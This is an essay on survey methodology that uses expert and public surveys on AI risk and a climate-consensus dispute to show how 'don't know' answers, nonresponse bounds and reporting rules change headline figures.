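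The gap between experts and the public on personal benefit is much more robust. Of the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them and 15% expected harm, compared with 24% and 43% of the public. Even if the entire unsure third of the public had answered "benefit", the public's share would have been 57%, still 19 points below the experts'. The size of the gap is less certain. Among those who answered "benefit" or "harm", 84% of the experts and 36% of the public expected a benefit, which narrows the gap from 52 points to 48 but widens the gap on harm from 28 points to 48.

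Forecasts about particular jobs fall between these two cases. Among experts, 62% expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers over 20 years, compared with 33% of the public. Between 13% and 26% of the public were not sure, depending on the job. If 26% were unsure about truck drivers and all of them had answered "fewer jobs", the public's figure would have been 59%, and the two groups would have seemed to agree.

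The experts' low rate of "not sure" answers may partly reflect who took part. McClain and colleagues did not weight the expert sample and note that it represents only the people who responded. Experts with firm opinions about AI may have been more willing to respond.

Without a "don't know" option, two groups can also give the same answer for different reasons. When asked how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, 38% of both the public and the experts said they were equally concerned and excited. For most of the experts that was probably a considered view, but some members of the public may have chosen it because it was the closest option to "not sure".

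## Designs and reporting rules that policymakers could rely on

Suppose a survey team asks 200 AI researchers whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 10%. Eighty say yes, 70 say no and 50 choose "don't know". The team could truthfully report that 40% of the researchers said yes or, by leaving out the "don't know" answers, that a majority of 53% did.

### What missing answers leave open

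The 53% describes all 200 researchers only if the 50 who ticked "don't know" would split the same way as the other 150. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. One reason to doubt it here is that, in surveys of the public, people who tick "don't know" tend to know less about the subject than people who answer.

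Without the assumption, the 50 might all lean towards no, which leaves 80 yeses, or all towards yes, which makes 130. The share therefore lies between 40% and 65%. In general, if a is the share of people who answer and s is the share of yeses among them, then

a × s ≤ share of yeses among everyone asked ≤ a × s + (1 − a)

Here a is 0.75 and s is 0.533. The two ends are always 1 − a apart, which is the share who gave no answer. Surveying 20,000 researchers instead of 200 would not narrow that gap if a quarter of them still chose "don't know".

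These bounds assume that every researcher has a leaning. If none of the 50 has one, 40% is the share of researchers who hold the view. The team can't tell which of the 50 have a leaning, so it needs to report both the 40% and how much higher the figure could go.

A team that must publish a single figure can choose the one with the smallest possible error. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, show that this is the midpoint of the bounds. In the example the midpoint is 52.5%, which can't be wrong by more than 12.5 points, whereas 53.3% would be wrong by 13.3 points if everyone who ticked "don't know" leaned towards no. They also want pollsters to stop relying on the usual margin of error, which covers only the luck of the draw, and to report a total margin of error:

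½ × √(a² / N + (1 − a)²)

N is the number of people who answered. With 150 answers, the total is 12.9 points. It would be about 4 points if the 50 "don't know" answers were missing at random, so most of the uncertainty in this result comes from those answers.

A team can narrow the bounds by assuming something about the missing answers, as long as it states the assumption.

| Assumption about the 50 who ticked "don't know" | Share who put the chance at 10% or more |
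|---|---|
| None | 40–65% |
| Between 30% and 70% of them would say yes | 47.5–57.5% |
| Their yes share is within 10 points of the others' | 51–56% |
| They would split exactly as the others did | 53% |

Readers can conclude that most researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance only if they accept the assumptions behind the third row. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" says that a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. Publishing the whole table lets readers stop at the last row they find credible.

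### When the bounds are too wide to use

The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case method in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the results were too wide to be useful. He was right about surveys that most people decline to take. Dominitz and Manski analyse a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, for which interviewers called more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532. Donald Trump had 54.4% of those who chose between him and Joe Biden. With no assumption about the other 98.6%, the estimate becomes 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points. If people who did not respond are assumed to have leaned towards Biden by up to 10 points more than those who did, it becomes 49.5%, give or take 5.1, so nearly all of the precision comes from the assumption.

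Nonresponse is also a problem in expert surveys on AI. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and 57.8% of those who answered the compulsory question put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. Without assumptions about the nonrespondents' views, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. It is a majority if nonrespondents were no more than about nine percentage points less likely to give such an answer.

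For the Grace survey, AI Impacts looked up demographic details for many nonrespondents and found that women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment. These differences are modest and partly offset each other, which makes a nine-point gap less likely. The gap is still possible because two researchers with the same gender and education may hold opposite views on AI.

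The bounds are much more useful for item nonresponse, where 5% or 25% of answers are missing instead of 85%. Manski (2016) calculated them for official American figures on household income, poverty and unemployment.

But narrow bounds don't prove that a survey is good. A team can make them very narrow by leaving out the don't-know option, since nearly everyone then gives an answer. ESPAI's average answer rate of 96% gives bounds only four points wide, but any guesses can't be told apart from the other answers.

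### The same check for a median

Many surveys on AI risk report a median instead of a share. If a is again the share who answer, the median for everyone asked must lie between two points in the ranked list of answers:

1 − 1/(2a) and 1/(2a)

When a quarter of the sample declines to answer, the median for the whole sample could lie anywhere between the answers one-third and two-thirds of the way up the list, ranked from lowest to highest. In one survey, that might mean anywhere from a 2% to a 15% chance of catastrophe. If half or more decline, the answers put no limit on the median.

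Grace's worst-case check on ESPAI uses the same reasoning. With 5% of answers missing on the compulsory question and about 10% on the extinction question, she placed the true medians at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the answers collected, almost exactly matching the formula. Both medians are still 5%.

Her check succeeds because few answers are missing. Suppose AI Impacts had offered a don't-know option on the compulsory question and 15% of researchers had ticked it, the same rate as in Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment with the American public. If the others still split as they did in 2023, only 49% of everyone asked would have given an answer of 5% or more, and the worst-case median would fall just below 5%. The worst case is unlikely, since it requires every missing answer to be below 5%, but we could no longer say that the median is at least 5% whatever the missing people think.

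### How climate scientists came to agree by 47%, 66% or 84%

Climate science has already had a public dispute over how to count "don't know" answers. In March and April 2012, the PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, a Dutch research institute, invited about 6,550 people to take a survey. Nearly all of them were scientists who had published on some aspect of climate change. The first question, which 1,868 people answered, asked what fraction of global warming since the mid-20th century was due to the greenhouse gases that humans had added to the atmosphere. *Climate Science Survey* (Strengers, Verheggen and Vringer, 2015) lists the ten possible answers: six ranges, one denying that the climate had warmed, "I do not know", "unknown due to lack of knowledge" and "other".

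The survey team called the last three answers "undetermined" and left them out of its main results. The best-known finding of *Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming* (Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues, 2014) is that 90% of respondents with more than ten peer-reviewed climate publications agreed that human greenhouse gases were the dominant cause of recent warming. Among all respondents, the result depended on the question and the denominator. The third question asked only how strongly greenhouse gases and other factors had contributed to warming, without percentages. The last column of the table applies the bounds formula to the published shares.

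| Question | Undetermined | Agreement, everyone | Agreement, undetermined left out | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What fraction of the warming is due to greenhouse gases? | 22% | 66% | 84% | 66–88% |
| How strongly did greenhouse gases contribute? | 4% | 83% | about 86% | 83–87% |

Verheggen (2015), in *PBL survey shows strong scientific consensus*, defends leaving undetermined answers out of the base. Of the 129 people who gave such an answer to the first question and added a comment, 100 said the question was difficult. He also argues that if the survey had asked for the exact percentage, from −200 to 200, perhaps only a handful of scientists would have answered. Counting everyone in the base would then put agreement at a few per cent, even though nobody had changed their mind about the climate.

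A blog post, Fabius Maximus' *The 97% consensus of climate scientists is only 47%* (2015), reached a far lower figure from the same data. Of the 1,222 respondents who attributed more than half of the warming to greenhouse gases, it counted only the 797 who put the likelihood of this above 95%. Those 797 are 43% of all 1,868 respondents, or 47% excluding the 164 who answered "I do not know".

The divisions are correct, but the 47% excludes only one of the three undetermined answers. Excluding all three raises it to about 55%, a majority. The post also counted people who were 90% to 95% sure as falling short of the position of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. But at the time of the survey, the IPCC described the link as "very likely", meaning a likelihood above 90%.

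A month later the figure was on American television. *Santorum cites flawed climate change figure, and misquotes it* (Qiu, 2015) explains how Rick Santorum, a Republican presidential candidate, came to say that 57% of climate scientists did not agree that carbon dioxide causes 95% of climate change. The blog's editor, Larry Kummer, had got the 57% by subtracting 43% from 100%. Santorum then presented the 95%, which was a level of confidence, as a share of the warming.

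Only about 13% of all respondents chose an answer that contradicted the claim that greenhouse gases caused more than half of the warming. The rest of that 57% either attributed most of the warming to greenhouse gases without saying they were more than 95% sure (about 23% of all respondents) or gave an undetermined answer (22%).

Verheggen had the better argument because the answers to the easier question supported his assumption. Nearly everyone answered it, and 83% of everyone asked agreed, close to the 84% he got by leaving out the undetermined answers to the harder question. This doesn't show that leaving out "don't know" answers is always right. Surveys of AI researchers have no easier question that could provide the same check for extinction. Without such a check, a team should publish the bounds. Doing so would also have helped in the climate dispute, where the bounds were 66% and 88%,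 so a majority of respondents attributed most of the warming to greenhouse gases however the undetermined answers were treated.

### A follow-up for people who decline

Election pollsters often ask undecided voters which way they lean. If a survey asks the same of the 50 researchers who ticked "don't know", and 18 lean towards yes, 12 lean towards no and 20 still decline, the share of yeses lies between 49% and 59%. The extra question narrows the range from 25 points to 10.

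Some people will report a leaning only because they were asked a follow-up question, not because they have a real opinion. A team can report leanings separately, as 80 firm yeses and 18 leaning yes. It should also let people decline a second time. In the New York Times/Siena College poll, 10% still did not choose a candidate after the pollsters had counted voters who were only leaning.

When the question asks for a number, the follow-up has to mention one. In economists' surveys of household income and wealth, someone who won't state their income might be asked "Is it more than $50,000?" and then, depending on the answer, about a higher or lower amount. *Nonparametric Bounds in the Presence of Item Nonresponse, Unfolding Brackets, and Anchoring* (Vazquez Alvarez, Melenberg and van Soest, 2001) explains that such questions can narrow the bounds on a median, but that mentioning an amount may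 bias answers towards it.

A survey on AI risk could randomly assign the threshold, asking some people "Is the chance at least 5%?" and others the same question with 10% or 20%. If people have real leanings, fewer should say "at least" as the threshold rises. If the same share says it at all three thresholds, the leanings contain little information and the team should leave them out of the bounds. One drawback is that a leaning of "at least 5%" doesn't show whether the person would go as high as 10%.

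### Measuring familiarity instead of filtering

A filter question lets people with no view skip the main question, but the evidence for it is weak. Van de Maat's filters removed only 5–6% of answers in a Dutch online panel, and Converse found that many Americans who had passed a filter still appeared to be guessing. A filter also changes which respondents the reported percentages are based on without readers noticing, since the people it removes never see the main question.

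A better design is to ask everyone the main question and measure familiarity separately. ESPAI already does this with a five-level question about how much thought people had given to smarter-than-human machines, which takes one extra click. The PBL team likewise asked climate scientists about their publications and depth of knowledge after the main questions, and found that agreement rose with expertise. Verheggen (2014), in *FAQ for the article “Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming”*, gives about 85% for all respondents and 90% for those with more than ten papers. The article itself, quoted in thinc.blog's *Rick Santorum Demonstrates the Technique of Fake Science* (2015), gives 96–97% for respondents who wrote the physical science volume of the IPCC's 2007 report.

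In ESPAI, by contrast, the median risk estimate was about the same whether or not respondents had thought about the subject. Policymakers should know which of these two patterns a survey shows. The answers of the best-informed respondents deserve more weight when those respondents largely agree, as they do on the causes of warming. Even considered answers are weaker evidence about the risk itself if thinking about the question neither changes the median nor reduces disagreement.

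### A split ballot in every expert survey

AI Impacts could easily offer a don't-know option to a random half of its respondents, because its software already sends most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents and varies the wording of some questions. Answers from the half without the option would remain comparable with earlier rounds.

A split ballot adds no time for respondents but makes each result less precise. With 100 researchers in each half, a gap of up to 14 points between the halves could easily be due to chance. With nearly 1,400 in each half, as ESPAI could have had in 2023, that figure falls below 4 points. A single split question can't show much in a small survey of officials or specialists, but the people running it could repeat the split in every round and pool the results.

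When only half the sample is offered a "don't know" option, that half's answers also show how far guesses might distort the other half's. Suppose 110 of 200 researchers (55%) say yes when forced to choose, while 15% of a matching group tick "don't know". Up to 30 of the 200 may have no view. Among the remaining 170, the share saying yes would be 47% if all 30 had said yes, and 65% if all 30 had said no. The published 55% therefore doesn't establish that most researchers with a view would say yes.

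Interviewing a few people in depth first would help the team interpret the results. Grace reports that AI Impacts tests its questions by asking people to talk aloud while they answer. The same interviews could show whether researchers who choose "don't know" have no view, can't choose a number or want to move to the next question.

### "Never" and "nobody can know"

The climate survey separated "I do not know", which describes the respondent, from "unknown due to lack of knowledge", which describes the science. Only 164 of the roughly 410 undetermined answers to the first question were "I do not know". A single don't-know option would have grouped scientists who had concluded that the evidence could not settle the matter with those who had never studied it. The team also asked people who gave no estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, why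 they had skipped the question.

This distinction matters even more in AI surveys because some experts firmly believe that nobody can put a probability on extinction. However, offering more ways to decline may lead more people to do so just to avoid the effort of estimating. If many people choose "nobody can estimate this", the team can check their written reasons to see whether they mean it.

"Never" is a forecast, unlike the answer that nobody can estimate the date. Suppose 100 researchers are asked when machines will be able to do every job. Seventy give a year, 10 say "never" and 20 say that nobody can estimate it. The 10 belong after the latest year in the ranking, and the 20 count as missing. The median for all 100 then lies between roughly the 30th and the 50th earliest of the 70 years, depending on what the 20 would have answered. Dropping the "never" answers, as Müller and Bostrom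 did when they calculated their averages, would put the median at about the 35th, which is earlier than the midpoint of those bounds, the 40th.

### Asking again and asking why

Interviewing the same people twice is the most direct way to find out whether they meant their first answer. In Converse's model, half of the guessers switch sides between interviews, so if 10 of 100 researchers give a probability above 10% in one interview and below 10% in another a few weeks apart, that suggests about 20 were guessing.

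Asking researchers the same question twice can overestimate or underestimate how many lack a firm view. Some will change their answer because they have learned something in the meantime, so the gap should be short and the team should ask whether anything has changed their minds. Others will write 5% out of habit both times and look as firm as someone who has studied the subject. Re-asking therefore detects careless or wavering answers better than habitual ones.

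The practical obstacles to interviewing the same respondents twice are small. The PBL team gave each respondent a unique code to stop people from answering twice, and analysed the answers under random identification numbers, so a team can match two interviews without storing names beside opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is already set up for repeat interviews. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, the first three of which covered different topics. Repeating a few questions from the previous month would show how stable the answers are.

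The panel also asks for written reasons, and experts' explanations average 92 words. Someone with no view finds it harder to write a paragraph than a number, and readers can see whether a forecast depends on chip supplies, regulation or no clear reason. But the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 15 minutes for ESPAI, and few busy researchers will agree to that every month. Written reasons also don't guarantee that someone has thought about the question, because a chatbot can write them.

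The climate survey suggests that asking for reasons mainly from people who decline would take less work. The 129 comments on undetermined answers gave Verheggen his best evidence in the dispute. A team should also plan time to read the answers, since those to the climate survey's open questions ran to a few hundred pages, and the 2015 report left them out.

### A model question set

The questions below combine these designs for a survey of AI researchers. No team has tested them together. They ask about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity because respondents are less likely to disagree about what that means than about what "severe disempowerment" means. The Forecasting Research Institute also uses this definition.

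| Step | Question | Answers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050? | A percentage (decimals allowed); "I have no view on this"; "I have thought about it but can't choose a number"; "Nobody can estimate this" | Everyone, but a random half sees only the percentage box and may leave it blank |
| 2 | If you had to choose, is the chance at least 5%? (or 10%, or 20%, chosen at random) | "At least that"; "Lower"; "I still can't say" | Anyone who gave no number in step 1 |
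| 3 | What are the lowest and highest chances you would consider reasonable? | Two percentages | Anyone who gave a number in step 1 |
| 4 | What is the main reason for your answer? | A sentence or two | Anyone who gave no number in step 1, and a random fifth of the others |
| 5 | By what year will there be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | A year; "The chance will never reach 50%"; "I have no view on this"; "Nobody can estimate this" | Everyone, but the half that saw only a box in step 1 sees only a year and "The chance will never reach 50%", and may leave the question blank |
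| 6 | Before today, how much had you thought about whether AI could cause a catastrophe? | Five levels, from "I can't remember thinking about this" to "This has been a particular interest of mine" | Everyone |
| 7 | Steps 1 and 5 again, three weeks later, and "Has anything changed your mind since last time?" | The same as the first time | A random quarter |

The risk question comes first because household respondents in Krosnick and Holbrook's experiments were most likely to choose "no opinion" late in a questionnaire. The familiarity question comes after the main questions because people who have just admitted to giving the subject little thought might feel they ought to decline. Both halves see "never" in step 5 because it is a substantive forecast and the experiment tests the don't-know options.

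In Step 3, only people who gave a number are asked for a range, because a range adds the most for them. A team could use a confidence rating instead, although a rating gives less information about which numbers the person would accept. On the first day, nobody answers more than five questions, and at most two require more than a single number or a tick.

A team that can add only one thing should choose the split in step 1. It would show how many AI researchers decline to answer when they can, which no survey has yet measured for catastrophic risk. It would also show whether the remaining answers differ from those collected with a percentage box.

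### A reporting standard

Teams can follow most of these rules without changing their questions, and journalists and officials can ask for whatever is missing.

1. Print the exact question and every answer option next to the result, and state whether people could skip it. A reader can't interpret "5% said they didn't know" without knowing whether "don't know" was on the form.
2. Give the number of people invited, the number who took part, the number who saw the question and the number who declined to answer it. Count "I have no view", "nobody can estimate this" and blanks separately.
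3. Report the share of everyone asked and the share of those who gave an answer side by side, and use the same base when comparing groups or years.
4. Give the bounds for each headline share or median with no assumptions, and then any narrower bounds with the assumption behind them.
5. Show the spread of answers as well as the middle. Adamczewski recommends this for ESPAI, where the median forecast gives full automation of work a 20% chance by 2048 but the middle half of the forecasts run from 1% to 60%. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, about half of the total variation in forecasts comes from experts' doubts about their own numbers, which the spread between experts leaves out.
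6. Report separately the answers of people who had given the subject little thought, and the results from each half of any split ballot.

In the example of 200 researchers, a report can follow the third and fourth rules in three sentences: "Of the 200 researchers we asked, 40% put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, 35% put it lower and 25% said they didn't know. Among those who gave an answer, 53% put it at 10% or more. If everyone had answered, the share would have been between 40% and 65%."

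For officials who read only the headline, a simpler rule is that it should be true at both the lower and upper bounds. "Most AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe" fails because the true share could be 40%. "Most AI researchers see less than a one-in-ten chance" fails because the share who see at least that chance could be 65%. "At least four in ten AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe" passes, provided the report also says how many of the invited researchers took part.
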